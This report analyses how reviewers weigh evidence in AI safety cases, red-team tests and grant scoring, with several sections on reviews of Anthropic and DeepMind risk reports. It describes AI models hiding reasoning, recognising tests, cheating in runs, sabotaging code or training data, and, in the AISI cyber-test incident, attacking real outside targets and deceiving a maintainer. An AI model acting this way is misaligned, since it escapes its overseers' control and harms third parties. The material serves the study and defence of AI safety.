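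These omissions matter less if the safety case was only a research exercise. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release, but they judged it by the standard for such a decision. They also described the gaps as typical of the field and praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and its tests. They meant their counter-arguments to show that the case did not justify its strong conclusion, not that Gemini would cause severe harm. By April 2026 the model had been in public use for about a year, which a reviewer assessing the model itself could have counted as evidence about its safety.

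DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but it does not seem to have published a reply. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording intentionally, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Narrowing the claim would drop part of what DeepMind meant to assert, but keeping it broad makes oversight a necessary part of the case. The reviewers found that DeepMind had assumed oversight would be effective without providing evidence.

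### METR's review of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the actions of Anthropic's deployed models would contribute to a later catastrophe. The report described nine pathways, including hiding weaknesses in code and poisoning the training data of future models. It made three general claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

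METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the claim about complex tasks and "mostly" agreed with the other two. It objected that a model might learn to pursue a bad goal without writing about it in its reasoning, and that Opus 4 might recognise when it was being tested, which would make Anthropic's alignment assessment (its search for signs of bad goals) less reliable. METR also said Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

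Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This one finding weakens two of the three claims, because a model that hides its reasoning can also hide its goals.

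METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of Opus 4's limited abilities and because of experience with earlier models. Relying on this separate argument was largely sound, since a model that often makes clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes is unlikely to carry out a complicated sabotage plan, whatever its goals. The argument is weaker for simple sabotage, and METR's objection about difficulty applied mainly to targeted sabotage of safety research and poisoning of training data. METR warned that current systems might be capable of such acts if a company took no precautions.

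### METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, had eight pathways and four general claims. Anthropic claimed that its training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of them, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, and that limits on the model's abilities, together with safeguards, made ambitious harmful action very difficult.

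In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers were "uncertain" about the third claim, that the model could not hide bad goals from the assessment. If a model can hide its goals, an assessment that finds no bad goals is weak evidence that it has none. The reviewers expected the model to recognise that many test scenarios were artificial, and they knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In METR's own tests, for example, they found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, although the two sets of tests were not strictly comparable.

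The argument that the model had limited abilities had also become weaker. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five had first answered differently but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought such a survey would not reliably detect dangerous new abilities. METR also wanted direct tests of how well the model could reason without revealing its thoughts.

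METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. Such a record is better evidence about a model's abilities than about its goals. If there is a 5% chance that the model has a dangerous ability, and public use would have revealed that ability 80% of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 1%. Secret sabotage, such as hiding a weakness in code for a future model to exploit, could easily go unnoticed for a few weeks. If public use would have revealed it only 10% of the time, finding nothing reduces a 5% chance of sabotage only to about 4.5%.

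In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined a separate argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. It found more problems with the survey of 16 employees. The lowest probability they could choose for the model replacing an entry-level researcher was "<50%", so even if everyone chose it, their estimates could have been anywhere from 0% to just under 50%. Anthropic had also recorded a negative response for one person who never directly answered the question. METR added that AI could dangerously speed up research without fully automating it, for instance if people still chose the direction but AI did everything else.

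METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests, and because the model had been in public use for months with no credible reports of it substantially automating any relevant field. However, the lack of such reports may be weak evidence that research inside Anthropic has not sped up, since outsiders would be slow to notice. Anthropic privately shared some internal monitoring results, which METR found useful but not sufficient.

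### Separate support or an averaged weakness?

METR rated both the supporting claims and the conclusion in each review.

| Review | Lowest rating of a supporting claim | Rating of the conclusion | Evidence that helped METR accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Mostly agree | Agree | Limited abilities and experience with earlier models |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Uncertain | Agree | Weeks of public use without major incidents |
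| Automated research by Opus 4.6, May 2026 | Uncertain | Agree | METR's own tests and months of public use |

Under a weakest-link rule, METR would have reported "mostly agree" in October 2025 and "uncertain" in both 2026 reviews. Its actual ratings of the conclusion stayed the same while support for the weakest claim fell. A reader who saw only those ratings would not know that the argument for Opus 4.6 depended more on evidence from outside Anthropic's report.

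But the weakest-link rule would also have treated separate arguments as if the conclusion needed all of them. Doubt about whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals undermines the alignment assessment, but not the claim that the model could not carry out an ambitious plan. METR agreed with that claim, so it could reasonably accept the conclusion while uncertain about the assessment.

Total risk cannot be very low if any one pathway carries a high risk, so Anthropic's conclusion about the total for Opus 4.6 depends on all eight of its pathway claims. METR fully agreed with that conclusion but only "mostly" agreed with three of the claims, which covered doing deliberately poor safety research, poisoning training data and sabotaging government decisions. It thought Anthropic's case on all three relied too much on the alignment assessment. If METR's ratings measure confidence on one scale, the conclusion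 should have received no more than "mostly agree". METR may have applied a less demanding standard to the total, since it described the risk as "not negligible", and the labels are coarse. Still, this is the clearest sign in the three reviews that a reviewer let strength on some necessary claims make up for weakness on others.

METR's severity labels also depend on its overall judgement. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the key conclusion, while a "critical" issue probably does. METR found no critical issues in any of the three reviews. In May 2026, however, it said it would probably have called some issues critical if it had lacked outside evidence and Anthropic had not supplied enough further evidence of low risk. The same flaw in the same report can therefore receive either label, depending on what else the reviewer knows, and a report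 with no critical issues may still contain an unsound step that the company's argument needs.

The labels also describe each issue separately, although small doubts about necessary claims can add up. METR listed eight significant issues in its review of the original Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and Anthropic's revision removed two of them.

A reviewer can avoid much of this confusion by judging separately whether the company's argument supports its conclusion and whether that conclusion is probably true. A veto belongs in the first judgment, while the second can include evidence that the company did not use. METR did this in May 2026, when it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. Barrett and colleagues judged only DeepMind's argument, so their negative review and METR's positive ones do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was more dangerous than Claude Opus 4.6.

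If a safety argument fails but its conclusion is probably true, a company may have good reason to keep using the current model, but it should not reuse the argument for the next one. Public experience with Opus 4.6 came only after its release, so it could not have supported the decision to release the model, and it is weaker evidence about a more capable successor. A Redwood Research post on a later Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, similarly relies less on the alignment assessment than on a prior judgement that models at that level are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That judgement also becomes less reassuring as models improve.

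METR has also tried to reduce its dependence on arguments that companies write. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR itself assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's arguments, by contrast, Anthropic supplied the confidential evidence and could veto publication, though it did not do so. METR reworded one minor point to protect confidential information and said this did not affect its main conclusions.

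By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept its risk estimate for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of the scale on its best task-based tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

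## Weighing red-team findings and repeated tests

METR accepted the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 partly because weeks of public use had produced no major incident. Developers also look for failures before release by running ordinary tests many times and by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. The right rule for turning the findings into a decision depends on what the test was able to show.

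### Possibility, frequency and severity

A test can show that a failure is possible, how often it happens, or how much harm it does. One confirmed case is enough to show that it is possible. If a safety case claims that a model never reveals one user's private data to another, a single leak makes the claim false, and a thousand later attempts without a leak don't make it true. One counterexample should therefore veto a claim of this kind. Whether the leak should also stop the release depends on the possible loss and gain, as with any other flaw.

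When each failure does limited harm, the failure rate matters more than any single failure. Every model gives some wrong answers, so a veto on wrong answers would reject every model. A developer can instead set a maximum rate, such as one wrong answer in 200, and test whether the model stays within it.

Failure rates are less useful for assessing deliberate misuse, because attackers don't choose their attempts at random. If one prompt in a million defeats a safeguard and somebody publishes it, everyone who copies it may succeed. So the developer needs to know how much skill, time and money it takes to find such a prompt.

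Severity needs its own scale, preferably in units such as deaths or dollars that a reviewer can multiply by the rate. Suppose a customer-service model gives a wrong answer costing $1 in one conversation out of 100, and exposes a database at a cost of $50 million in one conversation out of a million. The wrong answers cost one cent per conversation on average, and the exposures cost $50. Averaging the severity of the findings would hide this difference. One finding rated 10 and nine rated 1 have an average severity of 1.9. If the red team finds another 90 flaws rated 1, the average falls to 1.09, even though the system has more known flaws.

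### What a clean record can show

If a failure has probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability that it appears at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in 0.1% of uses, a tester who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once and a 37% chance of missing it. The same failure would occur about 1,000 times in a million uses.

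The same formula gives an upper limit on p after a clean record. The limit is the value of p at which n clean attempts in a row would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n.

| Attempts | Chance of seeing a failure with p = 0.1% | 95% upper limit on p if none fails |
|---|---|---|
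| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.03% |

Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses would take about three million attempts without a failure. Aircraft engineers face the same problem on a larger scale with failures per billion flight hours.

One failure in n attempts raises the upper limit on the failure rate only from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, or from 0.3% to 0.47% after 1,000 attempts. The first failure hardly affects a decision based on the rate, but it can overturn a decision that relies on the failure being impossible.

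The limit applies only to attempts like the ones in the test. Suppose an expert attacker would succeed 5% of the time and a novice 0.01% of the time. Sixty expert attempts would have a 95% chance of exposing the weakness, while 500 novice attempts would have only a 5% chance. If all 500 novice attempts fail, the developer can be fairly confident that novices succeed less than 0.6% of the time, but has learned almost nothing about experts.

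The tester must also notice the failures. If a monitor catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles to about 6/n. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

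The relevant rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of tests in which the model had a real opportunity to cause one. Dividing the four incidents by all 481 million transcripts gives about one in 120 million, which is nearly meaningless as a rate. All four happened in security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet, while the model had been told that it was in a simulation. An automated first pass flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and even those included many that were not security tests. The number of tests with a real opportunity is far smaller than 9.2 million.

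More attempts don't help if a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found no sign that the four models tested would sabotage safety research. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases when it didn't reason in writing and 36.3% when it did. Souly and colleagues caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it. Such a model's failure rate in tests would be close to zero whatever its rate in real use. After testing later models, including Claude Opus 4.7, AISI again said that its results could not show that models would never undermine safety work.

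### Averages that hide a floor

A model can have a high average score and still be much less likely to get everything right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture. The questions came in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would get all four variants right four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the stricter measure.

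Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure (63.0% against 92.4%).

The averages alone don't determine the stricter scores. If Opus 5.5 had the same independent chance of failing every question, it would get 16 right in a row only 23% of the time (0.912¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher because the model's failures are concentrated on certain questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it got right only some of the time.

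Repeating a question reveals unstable answers, but finding consistent failures requires asking different questions. In one family of questions, a single variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together produced 11 in 324. A tester who used only those three would have estimated a failure rate of 3% and missed the variant that failed 72% of the time. For the same reason, 1,000 repeats of one prompt don't count as 1,000 attempts in the 3/n formula unless the developer cares only about that prompt.

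Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had failed, so their results overstate how often models fail easy questions in general. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. Single-try accuracy is the relevant measure for a person who asks one question, but a company that chains 16 such steps together without checks needs all of them to be right.

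Averages across different behaviours have a similar weakness. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as honesty under pressure and accepting correction. An AI judge scored each response from 1 to 5. Scores for most good behaviours rose together, with 95.3% of the correlations between behaviours positive and one common factor explaining 60.2% of the variation. Petrova and Burden therefore suggest that future tests might use a few well-chosen behaviours to stand in for the rest.

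Self-preservation was the exception, as its correlation with the common factor was −0.113. With 24 models, a correlation needs to be about 0.4 in size to stand out from chance, so this one is too small to show a direction. Petrova and Burden read it to mean that better-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves. But a high mark on their scale is supposed to mean good behaviour, so the negative sign would mean that models with better marks elsewhere did slightly worse on self-preservation. The weak correlation does show that the other behaviours are a poor substitute for testing self-preservation directly.

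An average would hardly show the problem either. If 37 behaviours are weighted equally, a fall from 5 to 1 on one of them lowers the mean by only 0.11, less than the gap between the second- and third-ranked models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first overall with 4.66 but scored only 4.03 for robustness, which covers resistance to attempts to break a model's safeguards. Robustness was the lowest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three.

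These marks are also safer to average than to use for vetoes, because a veto depends on identifying the particular failure correctly. The AI judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.84, but the two rarely agreed on which of the listed failures had occurred, reaching only 0.11 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

### One severe event in 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

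If a clean run counts as 1 and any other run as 0, the average for the exercise is 0.92. That average combines models with very different results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models had no such runs, but they had only 44 runs in total, or about nine each. Nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%.

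Even the 21% is uncertain. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. But they were not fully independent, because one agent left instructions that later agents found and used. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the task led the agent to conclude that there was no permitted solution. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour was elsewhere.

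AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, without waiting for a better estimate. It later described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new", which it thought was reason enough for attention. Stopping was a sound use of a veto because pausing a test has little downside, and another run could have harmed somebody. AISI also judged each action by the harm it could have caused. Counting only actual harm would have given the worst attempt a severity of zero because a volunteer happened to be careful.

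The rate still affects what the event implies about this model and others. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated scenarios with a similar temptation and ran eight models through them. The table gives the share of runs in which each model attempted the full attack on an outside target, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it held back.

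| Model | Attempted the full attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

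The behaviour was therefore neither a one-off nor limited to one model. GPT-5.5's zero deserves less trust than the other model's zero. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so it might go further where the attack is easier. For either model, zero cases in 100 scenarios is still consistent with a rate of up to about 3% in scenarios of this kind.

Awareness of the simulation could distort the results in either direction. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily than it would a real target. Newer Anthropic models often suspected that the scenarios were testing their alignment, and may have behaved better as a result. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the newer models' lower rates to better alignment.

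In a smaller experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation and edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include an explicit instruction not to attack. The model still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but any rate in that range refutes a safety case that depends on the model always obeying such an instruction.

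### How release rules combine findings

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, used a weakest-link rule. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk. The model's overall score was its highest risk level in any category, which is equivalent to its lowest mark for safety (*OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*). OpenAI would release a model only if its score was medium or below after safeguards, and would develop it further only if the score was high or below. OpenAI (2025) repeated both limits in an update for that February's Paris summit. Because the limits applied after safeguards, OpenAI could respond to a bad score by fixing the problem.

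The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focuses on "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case set their threshold at $1 billion. A finding can therefore be severe enough for a veto on one organisation's scale and fall far short on another's, even if both agree on the facts.

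A single category can still trigger action. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards for release. Under the 2023 rule, a critical score after safeguards would have stopped further development as well as release. The two ratings are not directly comparable, because the new one describes what the model can do with the right tools and access. The safeguards include new monitoring, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put its computing overhead at about 20%.

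A threshold for what a model can do doesn't measure how often it does things nobody asked for. Before Astra's release, AISI also found that it took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). A rate like this can inform the decision about whether the safeguards are strong enough, but a company needs to say in advance what rate would be too high. Otherwise, strong results elsewhere can offset a high rate without anyone noticing.

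Other rules also keep the risks separate. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set capability levels for each area of risk and, before general release, required an adequate safety case for every level a model had reached. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave separate ratings for misaligned models and automated research. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI adds a check on the total. Companies that sign it must find both each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk acceptable before they put a model on the market. Checking the total is useful because risks can add up. Five independent risks of 0.9% would each pass a limit of 1%, but the chance that at least one of them occurs is 4.4%.

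Release rules don't necessarily cover accidents during testing, as happened in July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its systemic risk assessment to externally deployed models. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Since July, AISI has begun requiring testers to justify internet access each time in its own tests, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

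## Scoring grant proposals and research plans

Research funders choose between the same scoring rules as AI companies, but make many small decisions instead of a few large ones. A funder can usually tolerate backing a plan that fails, and some funders deliberately favour risky plans. AI models now also write research plans, and developers train them on scores in which a plan with a fatal flaw may lose only a tenth of the marks.

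### How three funders combine marks

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, sets a pass mark for each criterion and a minimum total. Under its *Evaluation Form* (2025), experts mark a proposal from 0 to 5 on excellence, impact and quality of implementation. A proposal normally needs at least 3 on each criterion and at least 10 in total. Marks of 4, 3 and 3 would therefore pass with 10 points. Marks of 5, 5 and 2.5 would fail despite totalling 12.5, because one is below 3, and a proposal with 3 on every criterion would fail because its total is only 9.

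Each pass mark applies to a whole criterion, so a strength can still offset a serious flaw within it. Excellence, for example, covers clear objectives and ambition as well as soundness of method. A mark of 2 means "significant weaknesses" and a 3 means "a number of shortcomings". An expert who finds the method unsound must decide whether the proposal's ambition can raise its excellence mark to 3.

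Some calls have two stages, and the first has a pass mark of 4 on both excellence and impact. Officials then set a minimum total score, normally 8 or 8.5, so that the funding requested in the remaining proposals is about three times the available budget. Horizon Europe's (2025) briefing for experts allows applicants to draft proposals with generative AI if they disclose it, and forbids experts to mark proposals down for it. If AI leads to more applications, the minimum total could rise even if the average proposal gets no better, because the minimum depends on how many proposals arrive.

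Horizon Europe's strictest vetoes apply whatever marks a proposal receives. It will not fund research aimed at human reproductive cloning, most research intended to make heritable changes to human genes, or military research. Proposals that succeed on scientific merit then go through a separate ethics review. According to Horizon Europe's *General Annexes* (2026), apparently a draft amendment, applicants can ask for a review of the procedure but not of the judgment on merit.

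The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) changed how it reviews most research grant applications due on or after 25 January 2025. Under its *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, reviewers score two factors from 1 (best) to 9 (worst): the importance of the research, and its rigour and feasibility. They mark the third factor, the team's expertise and resources, as appropriate or explain what is missing, but don't score it. NIH wanted to reduce the influence of scientific reputation. A famous team gets the same "appropriate" as an adequate one, so its fame cannot make up for a weak method.

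Reviewers also give an overall score. In a guide to the new system, NIH (2025) tells them not to calculate it by averaging the two scored factors. The importance score limits how good the overall score can be, because a strong method can't make an unimportant project important. A weak method or missing expertise can worsen the overall score, and the reviewer decides by how much.

| Importance | Rigour and feasibility | Average | Weakest link | Overall score under NIH's guidance |
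|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 2 or worse |
| 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 6 | 6 or worse |

NIH's limit works in only one direction. If a project would be worth V if it succeeded and has probability q of succeeding, its expected value is qV, which cannot exceed V. But qV is also close to zero when q is, even if V is large. A hopeless method should therefore also limit the overall score, but the guidance sets no such limit for the project in the first row.

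This freedom helps ambitious projects. An application "does not need to be strong in all categories" to be likely to have a major impact, and NIH (2025) tells reviewers in its training slides not to be risk averse. Missing expertise does not automatically lead to rejection either. Reviewers who suspect fabricated data or plagiarism should report it privately to the official in charge rather than treat it as another reason to lower the score.

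Other funders let a single enthusiastic reviewer secure a grant. Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025) describes a Danish scheme in which three members of a 21-person panel independently rate each anonymous application. Each reviewer can cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one. This resembles the disjunctive rule, under which one strength is enough, but applies to reviewers instead of criteria. Villum still keeps some vetoes. It checks eligibility before the panel's review and can disqualify an applicant after checking their CV.

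Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, calls such votes wildcards or golden tickets and says reviewers can use them once per funding call. The limit gives reviewers a reason to save the vote for a proposal they find exceptional. The US National Science Foundation has also tried golden tickets, but rebuilding.tech's *Experimenting with NIH Funding* warns that the results may not become public.

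### How reviewers react to a low score

Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested how reviewers respond to one another's scores. They ran experiments in two real grant competitions at a large US medical school, in which 369 reviewers produced 761 reviews of 97 proposals. The first gave awards of $500 or $1,000 for ideas about using computation in medicine. The second gave five awards of up to $50,000 for research on the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body.

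Each reviewer first gave an overall score, from 1 to 8 or from 1 to 9. Most then saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, supposedly from other reviewers, and could change their own. Lane and colleagues had made up these ranges, so they contained no information about the proposal.

Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Lane and colleagues call this a negativity bias. But reviewers who started with a very high score could see only lower or similar ones, and those who started with a very low score could see only higher or similar ones. Among the 430 reviews with a middling first score, where reviewers could be shown either lower or higher scores, the changes were 0.63 down and 0.56 up, a difference well within the margin of error. Adjusting for the exact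 first score widens it to 0.66 against 0.50. The experiments therefore show clearly that reviewers move towards other people's scores, but less clearly that they move further when those scores are lower.

Based on the full-sample figures, a lone critic would have much more influence than a lone enthusiast. If three reviewers start at 7, 7 and 3 and each moves by the average amount, their mean falls from 5.7 to 5.3. If they start at 3, 3 and 7, it rises only from 4.3 to 4.4. Based on the figures for middling scores, the changes would be more similar, with the first mean falling to 5.4 and the second rising to 4.5.

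The reasons reviewers gave also varied with the scores they saw. In the second experiment, 85% of the comments from reviewers who saw lower scores concerned the proposal's merits, such as its methods or likely impact, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after similar ones. Lower scores led reviewers to look for more weaknesses, and some of the weaknesses they found may have been real. The experiments did not measure whether the new scores were more accurate.

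A funder should therefore record every score before reviewers see each other's, especially if a low score can act as a veto. NIH collects preliminary scores but lets reviewers revise them after reading other critiques, so the same pressure could affect its final scores. Reviewers still need to discuss whether a possible decisive flaw is real, but they can do so without sharing scores.

### Risky work and the value of scores

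Averaging across reviewers can also work against unusual ideas. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) explain in *Choose Your Moments* that funding agencies typically use a simple average of reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ones. Suppose three reviewers give a bold plan 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and all give a safe plan 7. The safe plan has the higher mean (7 against 6.7) and the higher minimum (7 against 2), but the bold plan has the higher median (9 against 7). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists averaging as one cause of panels' caution, along with reviewers' preference for feasible work and the spread of negative opinions.

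The 2 could mean that the third reviewer doubts an unusual idea or has found that the experiment cannot work. A golden ticket is a good way to overrule the doubt, since the enthusiast may be right that the idea is promising. But if the third reviewer has found that the study has no way to measure its main result, the other reviewers' enthusiasm does not fix that flaw. A funder that uses golden tickets should ask for the reason behind any very low score before it pays.

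There is also some doubt about whether scores predict results at all. In parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, one speaker gave the opinion that grant reviewers often predict later impact no better than chance. Stafford's *Distributed Peer Review* concludes from a trial with a larger and wider group of reviewers than usual that funding selection is "fundamentally unstable" and involves a lot of luck. If different reviewers would have chosen different winners, small differences in score mean little, but reviewers may still catch very bad plans.

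Funders also usually see results only from the projects they fund, which makes scores look less useful than they are. If scores and results were normally distributed and had a correlation of 0.5 across all applicants, the correlation among the top-scoring fifth would be about 0.26. Reviewers might therefore be good at removing weak plans but poor at ranking strong ones. This would support vetoes for clear flaws and a lottery among the plans closest to the cut-off. Horizon Europe's *General Annexes* allow a similar approach, called "partial randomisation", for topics whose rules specify it.

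### What a portfolio can absorb

Suppose a grant costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of producing research worth 30 units. On average, such a grant is worth 2 units more than it costs, but a funder that makes only one has a 90% chance of getting nothing back. With ten independent grants, that chance falls to 35%. With 100, the chance that their total value is less than their total cost is under 1%.

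Each grant in this example gains B = 29 if it succeeds and loses L = 1 if it fails. Under the threshold B/(B + L), the funder should reject a plan only if its chance of failure is above 97%. Marking plans down heavily for a 90% chance of failure would therefore rule out grants well worth making.

This reasoning depends on each failure doing little harm. A company can lose more from one dangerous release than it gains from hundreds of safe ones, and if the harm is permanent and severe enough, the company may never get the chance to make up for it. Release decisions therefore need a much stricter rule than grant decisions, even if the same reviewers use the same criteria.

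The failures must also be largely independent. Plans from the same AI model might fail together because they share a mistaken theory or a faulty method, as in Bowkis and colleagues' hypothetical set of ten safety papers. A funder should check what such plans have in common before treating their risks of failure as independent.

Some flaws should still disqualify even a small grant proposal. One is a risk of harm beyond the grant, such as an experiment that could release a dangerous pathogen, because the loss could then exceed the budget. Another is a design that cannot answer the research question, such as a study with no valid measurement. Funding many of these studies doesn't help, because none of them has even the small chance of success that a risky plan has.

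A funder should also reject a design that would make a failed idea look successful. If a trial has no comparison group, patients who would have recovered anyway may make a useless drug appear to work. The loss then includes the consequences of people acting on the false result. Fabricated evidence also deserves a veto, because it makes the scores on the other criteria unreliable.

### How Goel and colleagues score AI-written plans

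Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained language models to write research plans without carrying out any of the research. An AI model extracted research goals from published papers, along with a list of features that a good plan for each goal should have. A second model cut each list to a ten-item rubric. The main model, Qwen3-30B, then wrote plans for the goals without seeing the rubrics, and a frozen copy of its original version used the rubrics to grade the plans.

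For each rubric item, the grader looks at the relevant part of the plan and lists any of seven general guidelines that it breaks. The guidelines require that part to:

- meet everything the item asks for
- give specific details
- have no overlooked flaws
- justify its choices
- avoid unnecessary cost and effort
- raise no ethical problems
- fit the rest of the plan

An item counts only if the plan breaks none of the seven rules. The score is the share of items that count, so scoring is all-or-nothing within each item but averaged across items.

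A plan can therefore score 90% even if its central experiment is unsound. If the flaw affects only one of the ten items, it lowers the score by ten percentage points, the same as a vague sentence about something minor. A plan with a sound experiment and vague passages on two minor items would score 80% and rank below the flawed plan. A flaw that affects several items lowers the score more, but only because the rubric happens to mention the experiment several times. If no item covers the experiment, the flaw may not lower the score at all.

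The training reward does include something close to a veto, but for length and format. In early experiments, training made the plans much longer. Goel and colleagues expected this, because a longer plan is likely to cover more items and AI judges tend to favour length. They limited the final plan to 750 words and subtracted 1 from the reward if a plan exceeded the limit or lacked the required format markers. The model could still reason at any length before writing the plan. A 700-word plan with an unsound central experiment can therefore score higher (0.9) than an 800-word plan that satisfies every item (0).

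Requiring plans to satisfy all ten items would have worked poorly. In tests with a smaller model, even the best version's plans satisfied only 29.7% of items according to Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger grader. Almost every plan would have failed, leaving the training algorithm with few differences to learn from. Experts also judged only 84% of the items necessary for a good plan, so a typical rubric has one or two items that a good plan could miss. A developer could instead label one or two items as essential, as Yu and colleagues did for questions about images, and average the rest.

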